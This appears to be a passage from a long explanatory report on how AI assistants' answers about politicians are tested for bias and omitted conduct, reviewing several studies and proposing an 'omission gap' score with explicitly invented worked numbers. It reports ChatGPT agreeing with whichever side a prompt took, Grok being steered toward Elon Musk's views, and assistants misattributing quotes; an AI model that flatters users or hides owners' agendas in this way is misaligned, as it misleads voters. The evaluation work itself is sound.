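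Asymmetric coverage comes closest to measuring whether an answer omits a public figure's actions, but OpenAI defines it in terms of viewpoints. A senator's vote is a fact rather than a viewpoint, so an answer can omit it and still describe her supporters' and critics' opinions at equal length. The grader would need a record of the vote to penalize that answer.

### Models as graders

In both companies' tests, a model graded its own answers and those of other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly higher marks for even-handedness to Gemini and Grok than to itself, so it didn't obviously favour itself. It could still have missed any biases it shares with the other models.

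Anthropic checked the grading by repeating part of it with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

High agreement is easier to reach when nearly every pair passes. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, roughly the average pass rate across the six models, they would both pass a pair 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. The 92% agreement is 10 points above that, which shows real agreement but is less impressive than it looks. For the opposing-perspectives score, Anthropic also adjusted the cutoff for Claude's verdicts to match GPT-5's as closely as possible, which would raise the agreement between them.

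The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic examined the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer said only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed these pairs because it gave more weight to substance and presentation.

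Claude's standard is better for summaries of politicians. If an assistant lists one senator's votes but says only that opinions differ about another, it hasn't treated them equally, even if both answers are polite. But both graders followed the same written instructions, so a company could change a model's score considerably just by choosing a different grader.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the Japanese study, calls the two companies' studies serious and thoughtful but gives three reasons not to rely on them. First, a model that absorbed a bias in training may be unable to recognize it. Second, models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Third, the public has little reason to trust companies that grade their own products.

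Hall and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put contentious questions to AI models, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and asked a representative sample of Americans whether each answer was slanted and in which direction. On average, respondents rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans perceived more of this slant, but even Democrats perceived it in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality.

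Hall's first and third objections are strong, but his alternative works much better for questions like the death penalty than for detecting missing conduct. On the death penalty, as he argues, no answer is objectively correct and the reader's sense of fairness is a reasonable standard. But a respondent who has never heard of a senator's vote can't notice that an answer left it out, and might find a smooth summary of the senator's campaign page perfectly neutral. Any grader, human or model, needs the record to catch such omissions.

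### Leaving someone out and getting them wrong

Neither company's test distinguishes between omitting something a politician said and attributing to her something she didn't say, though both faults matter a great deal to her. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured the two separately in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers.

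Standard measures of summary quality compare the whole summary with the whole source, so they can miss mistakes about who said what. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary debate about office spending in which John wants more doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, a common measure that matches words by meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

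To correct this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3, reconstruct what a particular speaker had said from each summary, then compared the reconstruction with the actual speech. Recall measures how much of the speech the summary kept, so low recall means omission. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker has support in the speech, so low precision means misrepresentation. With this method, the score for the swapped summary of the doughnut debate fell to 0.50, which is now correctly below the paraphrase's 0.56. The gap is small, so the scores are better for comparing groups of speakers than for judging a single summary.

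Precision and recall have to be read together. A summary that leaves a speaker out completely can't misquote her, so the researchers give it a perfect 1 for precision but 0 for recall.

Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate 96% of the time. Other models used in place of Qwen3 gave similar scores.

The summaries treated speakers unequally in three ways:

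- **Speaking order.** This had the largest effect. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind.
- **Language.** Speakers of languages with less text online were represented less faithfully, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, and the sample contained few speeches in the rarest languages.
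- **Party.** Most models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely, and the Claude models showed this most clearly. The difference was in recall, so members of other parties lost more of their content but didn't have more false statements attributed to them.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't reduce the order effect. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced it, although the differences between languages and parties remained. An assistant that has retrieved twenty documents about a politician faces a similar task, and it might omit a vote mentioned in the tenth just because of its position. Nobody has shown that the same remedy works for this task, but extracting the statements and actions from each document before writing the answer would be a sensible precaution.

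Of these methods, this one comes closest to what a summary of someone's views needs, because it starts with what the person said. But a debate covers only what members say, so a summary could reproduce a member's speech on refugees perfectly and get full marks even if she then voted the other way.

### Forum AI's 90% figure

In May 2026 Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, published what it believes is the largest independent assessment of how AI handles news and current events. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics and other news. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the questions produced 12,542 "expert-judged" answers.

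Forum AI recruited former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both parties to define good answers. The experts didn't read all of the answers themselves, so Forum AI adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains that the judges learn from the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts. This is more careful than asking a chatbot for its opinion, but the judges would still disagree with the consensus in about one case in seven.

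They found at least one factual error in about 30% of all answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. For answers about elections, the error rate was nearly 36% overall and almost 52% for Grok. Almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios cover only the failed answers, so they don't show how often each assistant was slanted.

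Forum AI's finding that 90% of answers about elections failed in some way attracted the most attention. An answer failed if it had a factual error, a partisan lean, or poor sources, such as foreign state-controlled media. An answer that gets a senator's vote wrong therefore counts the same as an accurate answer with one link to China's Global Times. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, used the figure in a headline that called the tools "wrong 90% of the time", but Forum AI found an error in 36% of the election answers.

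The other 54% must have failed on bias or sources alone. Across the whole study, however, just under a quarter of answers failed the neutrality check and 15% cited state-controlled media, so at most 40% failed on either count. Either election answers did much worse than average on these points, or the judges also marked down other kinds of sources. Forum AI counts commercial sources separately and found them in more than 45% of all answers. Without a breakdown for elections, readers can't tell much from the 90% figure about how seriously the answers would mislead a voter.

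The individual errors are more informative. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the assistants misattributed quotations to public figures hundreds of times and that Claude did so most often. In one case, Claude attributed two quotations about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Yet Claude had the best average score for source quality, so an assistant can use good sources and still copy them incorrectly. In another case, ChatGPT said it wouldn't call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist of corrupt politicians with Trump as "the clearest top case".

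Forum AI also used two opposing prompts, one asserting that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever prompt it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either.

Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data, according to The Star. Statement asked the four chatbots for comment, but their replies are weak evidence because a chatbot has no special information about how someone tested it. Still, ChatGPT's reply included the reasonable point that the test measures how closely answers match professional newsroom standards, which is not quite the same as whether they are true. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies need outside evaluators.

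Hall advises Forum AI. In its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he presents Forum AI's judges as a solution because they are independent of both AI companies and the government. That independence addresses his complaint about companies grading themselves, but only part of his complaint about AI graders. Forum AI trained its judges to agree with experts rather than the public, and Hall had earlier warned against an "'expert'-driven monoculture" in deciding what counts as evidence.

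Journalists graded AI answers about current affairs in a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31%, inaccuracies 20% and missing context 14%. The missing-context category is useful because an answer can leave out context without containing a false statement. A journalist might count an omitted vote as missing context if they knew about the vote.

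These methods can produce very different results for the same assistant. Grok 4 was one of the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test. Hall's respondents, who rated models released by late summer 2025, considered Grok the most left-slanted. In Forum AI's study the following spring, Grok's slanted answers mostly leaned right. Grok changed over those months, but the tests also used different tasks: arguing for assigned positions, giving opinions on moral questions, and answering questions about the news. Someone who wants to know how Grok would summarize a senator's record can't simply pick one of the three results.

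### A model's own leaning

Other researchers test which side a model itself would take. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues had nine models, mostly small or older ones, vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments (*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, 2026). They compared these votes with the parties' votes, so they needed no grader. The models generally voted most like left-wing and centre-left parties and least like right-wing conservative ones.

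A second experiment is more relevant to politicians. The researchers kept the text of each motion the same but attributed it to each party in turn. A party's score was the model's support for motions with that party's label minus its support for the same motions without a label. If a model backed 60 of 100 motions without a label and 45 with a party's label, that party's score would be −15. Right-wing parties had the most consistently negative scores, especially with GPT-4o mini. The party's name alone changed the model's judgment of identical text, and the same could happen when an assistant decides whether a senator's vote contradicts her promise.

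*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 X posts by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition groups in 23 countries. For each post, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about whether they supported its position, then wrote a reply and a comment. A separate model classified the written reactions. When people checked a sample, it had classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. The researchers excluded posts on which a model's reactions contradicted each other. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

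A model's political leaning is a reason to check its summaries, but it doesn't show that they are unfair. Many reporters accurately describe politicians they dislike. A model with no leaning could still write a flattering summary if its search found only the campaign's website.

### Which faults the tests would catch

Suppose a senator says she supports tenants but has voted against ten bills to help them. The tests above would catch some faults in an answer about her views on housing if testers adapted them to questions about people.

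| Fault in the answer | Tests that could catch it |
|---|---|
| It refuses to discuss her but discusses her opponent | Anthropic's paired prompts; OpenAI's refusal axis |
| It praises her to supporters and attacks her to critics | OpenAI's slanted questions |
| It attributes another politician's words to her | Cunningham and colleagues' precision; Forum AI's accuracy check |
| It leaves out half of what she said in a speech | Cunningham and colleagues' recall |
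| It takes its facts from a foreign state broadcaster | Forum AI's source check |
| It leaves out her ten votes | None of them reliably |

The answer in the last row could leave out the politician's votes and still be accurate, polite, well sourced and identical for every user. A paired-prompt test would score it well if the answer about her opponent also left out his votes. A grader might know about the votes, but none of these tests requires the grader to look them up. The omission study by Noels and colleagues comes closer to detecting the problem, but its method misses any fact that the other models also leave out. To catch the omission, a tester would have to list her votes before reading the answer.

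## Testing whether an answer leaves out conduct

The test below checks an assistant's answer item by item against lists of what a politician has said and done. It combines published methods for finding omissions in machine-written text. Its combined score, the omission gap, is only an illustration that no study has validated, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

The test has six steps:

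1. Choose public figures and match them by office, prominence and party.
2. Have reviewers with differing politics agree on three dated lists for each figure: statements on an issue, actions consistent with them, and contrary actions.
3. Weight each item by its importance.
4. Ask the assistant neutral, friendly and hostile versions of one question, several times each, with search on and off.
5. Count how many items from each list every answer includes.
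6. Average the results for each figure, then compare groups of figures.

### Checking for what is missing

Most methods for checking AI text fact by fact measure only precision, so an answer containing only three true statements gets a perfect score. To detect omissions, a tester has to measure recall, which here means the share of the listed facts that the answer includes.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured both how many relevant facts an answer covered and how many of its claims had support. For each question, they retrieved documents, had a model split them into short facts, and had a grader model check which facts the answer covered. They tested six models, all small or dated, on 183 biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The most complete model covered only 11% of the facts, but just 14% of its claims had support, so the checking was probably harsh.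 A more useful finding is that the models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. A profile of a senator might therefore include her office and party but few of her votes.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) applies recall to political opinion. It defines coverage as the share of one side's key points that a summary includes. If critics of Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, make three main points and a summary includes two, its coverage is 0.67. Like OpenAI's axis for asymmetric coverage, this measure covers viewpoints, not actions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to addressing omitted conduct. Its list of bias types defines cherry-picking as presenting only facts that support one narrative "while omitting readily available contradictory information".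 A tester who has a list of the figure's actions can count such omissions.

### Choosing figures and writing the lists

How to match the figures depends on the comparison. To compare parties, a tester might pair a Democratic senator with a Republican senator who has served about as long and gets about as much press coverage. To compare senators with governors, the tester would match on party and prominence instead. Prominence matters because models are trained on more text about famous people, so a difference between a famous Democrat and an obscure Republican may come from fame rather than party. The paired politicians don't need equally good records, because the tester checks each answer against the lists for that politician. Rozado's study of tone couldn't allow for differences in their records.

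At least two reviewers with opposing politics should search the same official records for the same issue and period before they see any assistant's answer. A third reviewer who knows legislative procedure and has no strong party ties can help settle disputes. Each contrary action has to pass the tests for a contradiction. Reviewers will probably disagree most about the statements, as the pledge researchers did. They can put items they can't agree on in a separate list so the tester can score answers with and without them.

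Reviewers also have to decide how large an item is. Ten votes against ten similar bills should usually be one item, such as "voted against all ten tenants' bills from 2015 to 2025". Otherwise a single sentence in an answer would earn ten points. The rule for counting an item as included should be strict. Jafari and colleagues count a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had only the answer would be confident that the fact is true. Under this rule, "her record on housing is mixed" doesn't cover any vote.

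For the weights, Jafari and colleagues had a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and combined the two:

importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the included facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. Suppose five contrary actions have weights of 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 6.5. An answer that includes only the most important action scores 0.31, and one that includes only the least important scores 0.08. Without weights, both would score 0.20. When the subject is a politician, the reviewers should rate importance themselves, because a model's judgment of importance is part of what the test examines.

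### Asking the question

The question has to call for information about conduct, because otherwise an answer can rightly leave it out. "Where does Senator X stand on housing?" calls for her actions as well as her statements, but an answer to "What does her website say about housing?" doesn't need to mention her actions. The friendly version can ask why she is "so good" on housing, and the hostile version why she is "so bad". The lists stay the same for the neutral, friendly and hostile versions, so a change in recall shows how far the assistant selects facts to suit the user.

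In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder cue, a line such as "I am a Democrat". They asked 12 models 573 questions in 22 variations, some of which included such a line. All the models they analysed were sensitive to these lines to some degree, Gemini models the most and GPT models the least. Newer models have since replaced these, but testers can reuse the design.

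Running each version with search on and off helps to locate the cause of an omission. The tester should also save the pages that the search returned. If they include a roll call that the answer doesn't mention, the model dropped it while writing. If the search never found the roll call, the fault is in retrieval. Each run should start in a new conversation with memory features off and use the model's normal randomness setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering this setting changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score less precise.

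With 60 figures, three wordings, two search settings and five runs, the tester would have 1,800 answers. Checking each answer against a list of 18 items would require 32,400 checks, so a grader model would have to do most of them. *LongRecall* (2025) describes a method in which a model splits the answer into separate facts, narrows down the possible matches by wording and meaning, and then checks whether a match implies the listed item.

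Asking a model directly which facts an answer leaves out is simpler and may work as well. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. They checked 50 of its outputs by hand and found 88% fully correct, compared with 66% and 48% for two more elaborate methods. The same model's answers averaged 0.83 with the direct method and 0.71 with one of the others, so a tester shouldn't compare scores from different methods.

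Graders may also be politically biased. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, used four model-based measures to score summaries of left-wing and right-wing commentary. For most models, summaries of left-wing views scored higher on the coverage measures, and summaries of right-wing views scored higher on the faithfulness measures. Deas and McKeown suspect some of the bias is in the measures. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions for each party separately.

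### Scoring one answer

Suppose the lists on housing for an imaginary senator contain eight statements, five consistent actions and five contrary actions. An answer about her includes six of the statements, four consistent actions and one contrary action. It attributes three of the six statements to her, with wording such as "she says she supports rent control", and presents the other three as fact.

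| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of statements | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Recall of consistent actions | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Recall of contrary actions | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Omission gap | 0.80 − 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Attribution | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The omission gap is the recall of consistent actions minus the recall of contrary actions, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A gap of 0.60 means the answer strongly favours the senator in its choice of actions. If it had included one consistent action and four contrary ones, the gap would have been −0.60, an equally strong bias against her.

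The omission gap measures something closer to proportion than to equal space. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) uses separate scores for whether a news summary gives each political side equal space and whether it keeps the proportions of its sources. If a senator has nine consistent actions and three contrary ones, an answer with three consistent actions and one contrary action has a gap of zero. An answer with two of each makes this mostly consistent record look evenly split, and its gap is 2/9 − 2/3, or about −0.44.

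The gap can't be calculated for a politician with no contrary actions, and it is very unstable for one with only one or two. A tester should leave these people out of the averages and report them separately. The gap also doesn't measure false statements, so the tester needs to check accuracy too.

### Comparing two groups

The tester can now average the gaps for each party and subtract one average from the other. Four imaginary assistants show why the difference between the parties isn't enough:

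| Assistant | Average gap, Democrats | Average gap, Republicans | Difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Describes both parties' records fairly |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Flatters everyone |
| C | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | Accuses everyone |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Flatters Republicans more |

A developer that published only the difference between the parties' averages could give assistant B a perfect fairness score, even though voters who used it would rarely learn about a broken promise. The developer should publish both averages too. But an average can still hide errors that cancel out. If an assistant has a gap of 0.60 for ten Democrats and −0.60 for ten other Democrats, the party's average is zero. A chart with one dot for each politician would show these errors.

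An assistant that mentions hardly any actions will also have a gap near zero for everyone. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem when Phi-4 summarized European Parliament debates. It left out so many speakers that they could detect its tilt toward left-of-centre parties only when it first summarized each speech separately. A tester should therefore report the recall scores along with the gap.

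### How certain the result is

Suppose a tester chooses 20 politicians from each of two parties and asks about each one 20 times. The 800 answers are about only 40 people. When a model answers the same question several times, Miller recommends averaging those answers first and calculating the uncertainty from the averages. Here, the tester should average the 20 answers about each politician and calculate the uncertainty from the 40 averages.

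If the 20 averages in each party have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√20, or 0.067, for each party and 0.095 for the difference between them. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.19. A tester who treated all 800 answers as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.35, would get a margin of only ±0.05. A difference of 0.10 between the parties would then look like clear evidence of bias, when it could easily have come from the choice of politicians. Using real test results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correct standard error for related questions could be three times the one calculated by treating them as independent.

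Even 40 politicians may be too few. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 independent groups as the usual minimum for one common way of calculating such errors. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Matched pairs can help because the tester can subtract one politician's gap from the other's, which reduces the uncertainty if the two gaps tend to rise and fall together.

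A tester with a limited budget should add politicians before adding runs, because more runs help less. Metaxa and Engler advise repeating a prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, which makes sense for a claim about how an assistant describes one senator. Miller gives an example of an average over many questions, in which two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two-thirds.

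The tester should also say which claim the result supports. *New Report* (2026), from the U.S. standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on all similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the chosen questions but not on the wider set. Likewise, a tester needs less data to establish how an assistant described 40 particular senators than to show that it favours a party.

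### Longer answers include more

Longer answers usually have higher recall because they have room for more facts. In one question set that Jafari and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list. It had the highest recall of the six models, 44%, but the lowest precision, 29%. GPT-4o mini made only about five claims per fact, with a precision of 39%, and had almost the same recall, 43%, so a model can also improve its recall by choosing facts better.

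Subtracting one recall score from another removes only part of the effect of answer length. With five actions on each list, an answer that mentions one action can't have a gap larger than 0.20, while an answer that mentions five can have a gap of 1.00. Short answers can therefore look fairer than they are. To correct for this, the tester can report what share of the included actions are contrary. In the worked example, that share was one in five, although contrary actions made up half of the record.

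It also helps to run the test both at the assistant's usual length and with a limit of, say, 150 words. The usual length shows what users see, and the limit makes it easier to compare assistants that write at different lengths.

### Who writes the lists

The people who write the lists decide what counts as an omission, and they may be biased. Suppose partisan reviewers add five trivial votes to the imaginary senator's contrary actions. The answer now includes one of ten contrary actions instead of one of five, so its gap rises from 0.60 to 0.70. It seems more flattering although it hasn't changed. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which penalizes a model for leaving out misinformation if the reference texts contain it.

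Several precautions can reduce this bias:

- Reviewers can start from every final vote on the issue in the official index and give a written reason for each one they remove.
- They can give trivial votes little weight. A vote rated 1 for both relevance and salience has a weight of zero and doesn't affect the score.
- The tester can publish the lists and ratings for most politicians so that others can challenge them. Keeping some lists private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.
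- The tester can score the answers with the agreed lists, then with each side's preferred lists. If one party's gap is larger every time, the choice of items probably isn't the cause.

These remedies are only partial. Reviewers from two parties may overlook the same conduct, particularly on issues where the parties agree. Because the reviewers must agree, a partisan on either side could remove an accurate but embarrassing vote. Reviewers also cannot list conduct that left no public record.

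The objection is weaker when a tester compares two assistants, or two versions of one assistant, because any bias in the lists affects both. It is strongest when the tester compares parties, since a slanted list can create a difference even if the assistant treats both parties alike.

### Repeating the test over time

A developer can change an assistant the day after a test. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization, Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers need to ask the same questions daily or weekly instead of testing once. They call AI systems dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in larger software and personalized, or "DEEP". Because the answers are ephemeral, someone studying an election afterwards cannot find out in December what an assistant would have said about a senator in October unless someone asked it then and kept the answer.

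Metaxa also helped to build AI Watchman, a monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). It regularly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. GPT-4.1's refusals on content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began to refuse some content about it. Its refusals returned to normal a week later, according to Metaxa and Engler, so a single test in August or October would have missed the change. The timing doesn't establish why either model changed. AI Watchman detects only refusals, so monitoring for omitted conduct would require lists like the ones above.

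Cen and colleagues questioned their models almost every day from July to November 2024 and found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the answers, some with no known explanation. To help interpret these changes, they separated questions whose answers should stay the same from those whose answers might change with the news. A test of omitted conduct could do the same by including politicians who have died or retired. Thomas Jefferson's record won't change, so a sudden jump in his omission gap would point to a change in the assistant or its sources. If the gaps change only for sitting senators, recent events may be the cause, and the reviewers should check whether the lists need new votes.

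Cost is the most immediate barrier to testing, and Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to give researchers cheaper access. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies whose products they test. A group with little money could test answers about a small, fixed set of politicians every week, and run the full test only for major new models and in the last month before an election.

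## When an answer is used as political evidence

Most people who object to an assistant's answer about a politician post a screenshot rather than run a test. Some offer it as proof about the politician and others as proof that the company behind the assistant is biased. Officials have also used answers to justify investigating the companies. A screenshot can be good evidence for one of these claims and useless for another. If an assistant gets a senator's vote wrong, its answer proves that the assistant made a mistake but isn't reliable evidence about the senator.

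### Quoting an assistant about a politician

An answer is never better evidence about a politician than its sources. A senator's opponent should cite the roll call as proof of her vote rather than ChatGPT's report of it. If ChatGPT is wrong, an opponent who cites it spreads a false claim. This risk is considerable, since Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government.

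A Harley-Davidson dealership used an AI answer as evidence against Robby Starbuck when it posted a screenshot of a false answer about him and the 6 January attack. That was a quarrel between a business and an activist, but a campaign could do the same to an opponent. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt also cited a chat with Grok as proof.

Answers about a politician's character are even weaker evidence. In a study of the 2024 U.S. election, Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate was most trustworthy, most divisive and so on. The models most often associated Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and often linked Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". A Democrat could accurately write that AI models associate Trump with corruption, but the association comes from the text the models learned from and adds no evidence about his conduct.

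The associations also changed during the campaign. After Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, the models associated Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy", according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, although his record as president was the same. The models were also inconsistent about who would win. When Cen and colleagues worked out the predictions implied by the models' answers to exit-poll questions, some favored Harris and others Trump, so each campaign could have quoted a prediction that it would win.

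### Fox News and Graham Platner

In May 2026, Fox News tested how AI assistants handled one of its own stories. It had just reported on old Reddit posts by Graham Platner, a Democrat running for the Senate in Maine. The posts came from a deleted account that Platner had previously acknowledged was his. Some were crude sexual comments, and in others he appeared to mock a U.S. soldier who had nearly died in combat. Fox asked three assistants, "What are the latest major developments involving Graham Platner?"

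All three covered his rise in the race. They differed in what they included about Reddit:

| Assistant | What it wrote about the posts |
|---|---|
| Gemini | He had faced "scrutiny" over his "past online footprint"; no details |
| ChatGPT | The posts were "back at the center of the campaign" because Republicans were using them in attacks; no details |
| Claude | He had once written that he had "become a communist"; nothing on the newer stories |

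A fourth assistant, Grok, cited Fox's report, according to an official of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against media bias.

Fox concluded that the three assistants had largely ignored the controversy. That is fair of Gemini but less so of ChatGPT, which gave the posts one of its four bullet points. ChatGPT repeated the mistake it had made with Roy Cooper's record on crime by describing the dispute instead of the conduct. Readers learned that Republicans were attacking Platner over his posts, but not what he had written. The first source it gave on the subject was a Bangor Daily News article behind a paywall.

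The test therefore supports only the claim that a voter who asked that question in that week could have come away without knowing what was in the posts, although the evidence for them was strong. This matters because many voters would want to know that a candidate had mocked a wounded soldier.

Fox's report doesn't show that the assistants were protecting a Democrat. Fox described one answer from each assistant and didn't report which versions it used, whether the accounts had memory switched on, or whether it asked more than once. It also asked about only one politician. To show a partisan difference, it would have needed to ask the same question about a Republican with an equally recent and well-documented embarrassment. If the assistants were just as vague about the Republican, slow searching or a bland style would be a more likely explanation than partisanship.

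The story was only days old, and search tools can take time to pick up new pages. That excuse is weaker for Claude, which cited a Time magazine profile of Platner published the day before. Claude wasn't avoiding Fox either, since it cited an older Fox story for the "communist" remark and included Platner's explanation that it was a joke.

Fox also had an interest in the result, because it judged the answers partly by whether they acknowledged its own report. But whether a report is a "major development" depends on how many other reliable outlets have covered it. Grok's citation of Fox is weak evidence in the other direction, since it reached Fox through an advocacy group, and an assistant can cite Fox because it searched well or because it prefers right-leaning sources.

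In another example from the same article, the Media Research Center reported that in January 2026 ChatGPT denied that anyone had assassinated Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist killed in September 2025. One answer is enough to prove the error but not a motive, because a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2025 and that didn't search would have made the same mistake about a victim from the left.

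### The complaint about Grok

Critics on the left make a similar complaint about Grok. In July 2026, The New Republic argued that xAI was the only company with a documented record of steering its chatbot toward hidden political goals. It cited the instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk spread misinformation, Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, and answers from May 2025 in which Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" when asked about baseball.

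This evidence is stronger than Fox's because it includes Grok's instructions and reasoning logs, one of which read "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration", so outsiders didn't have to guess the cause from the answers alone. But the incidents were about a year old when the magazine used them, and xAI had changed Grok since. They prove that something distorted Grok's answers in 2025, but they don't show how it described politicians in the summer of 2026.

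The New Republic also claimed more than its examples support when it wrote that xAI steers Grok "on purpose" toward Musk's politics. xAI blamed one incident on an employee and another on the model's reasoning. Those explanations may be self-serving, but the article doesn't rebut them. The article also conceded that most chatbots lean left by the available measures, and that Americans in a 2025 survey rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies. It partly explained the lean with Stephen Colbert's joke that reality has "a well-known liberal bias". The joke gives no reason to think any particular answer was accurate, so someone who rejects Fox's inference from a single question should reject this explanation too.

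The confusion about Grok comes partly from which tests people choose. In 2025, researchers at the think tank Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* On one quiz, Grok had moved clearly to the right since an earlier test, but the other placed it on the left as an "establishment liberal". A conservative and a progressive could each have posted a genuine result that supported their complaint.

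Groups outside the parties also test assistants on their own material. The Election Truth Alliance argues that voting data from 2024 contain unexplained anomalies. For *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict* (Election Truth Alliance, 2026), it gave 45 models identical charts with and without labels that identified a U.S. election, and most models' conclusions changed. This is a better design than Fox's because it changes one thing at a time. But the label also lets a model use what else it has learned about that election, so a different conclusion could reflect bias or better information.

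### How much answers vary

The 2024 election study collected more than 16 million answers, and some of the variation among them is hard to explain. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no access to the web, and the researchers had turned off its built-in randomness. Yet when they asked it whether any recent stories about Biden might affect the election, one answer discussed his approval ratings and the investigation of his son Hunter, while a later one listed classified documents, his age and the economy. A screenshot of either answer would have looked like Gemini's settled view of Biden's problems.

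Cen and colleagues questioned the models through their APIs, the connections that other software uses. They explain that chatbots limited the number of questions and that removing personalization was difficult at the time. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from APIs may not hold for chatbots.

For the 2026 midterms, MIT researchers built a public dashboard, the LLM Election Observatory. They asked several assistants the same questions every few days and varied the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that in September the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. But Adam Berinsky, one of the team's leaders, advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

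Princeton researchers measured how real users' histories affected ChatGPT's answers about the election. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last four days before the vote. A browser extension sent each question through the user's own account twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two models, which were not told which answers had used memory, then rated them from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

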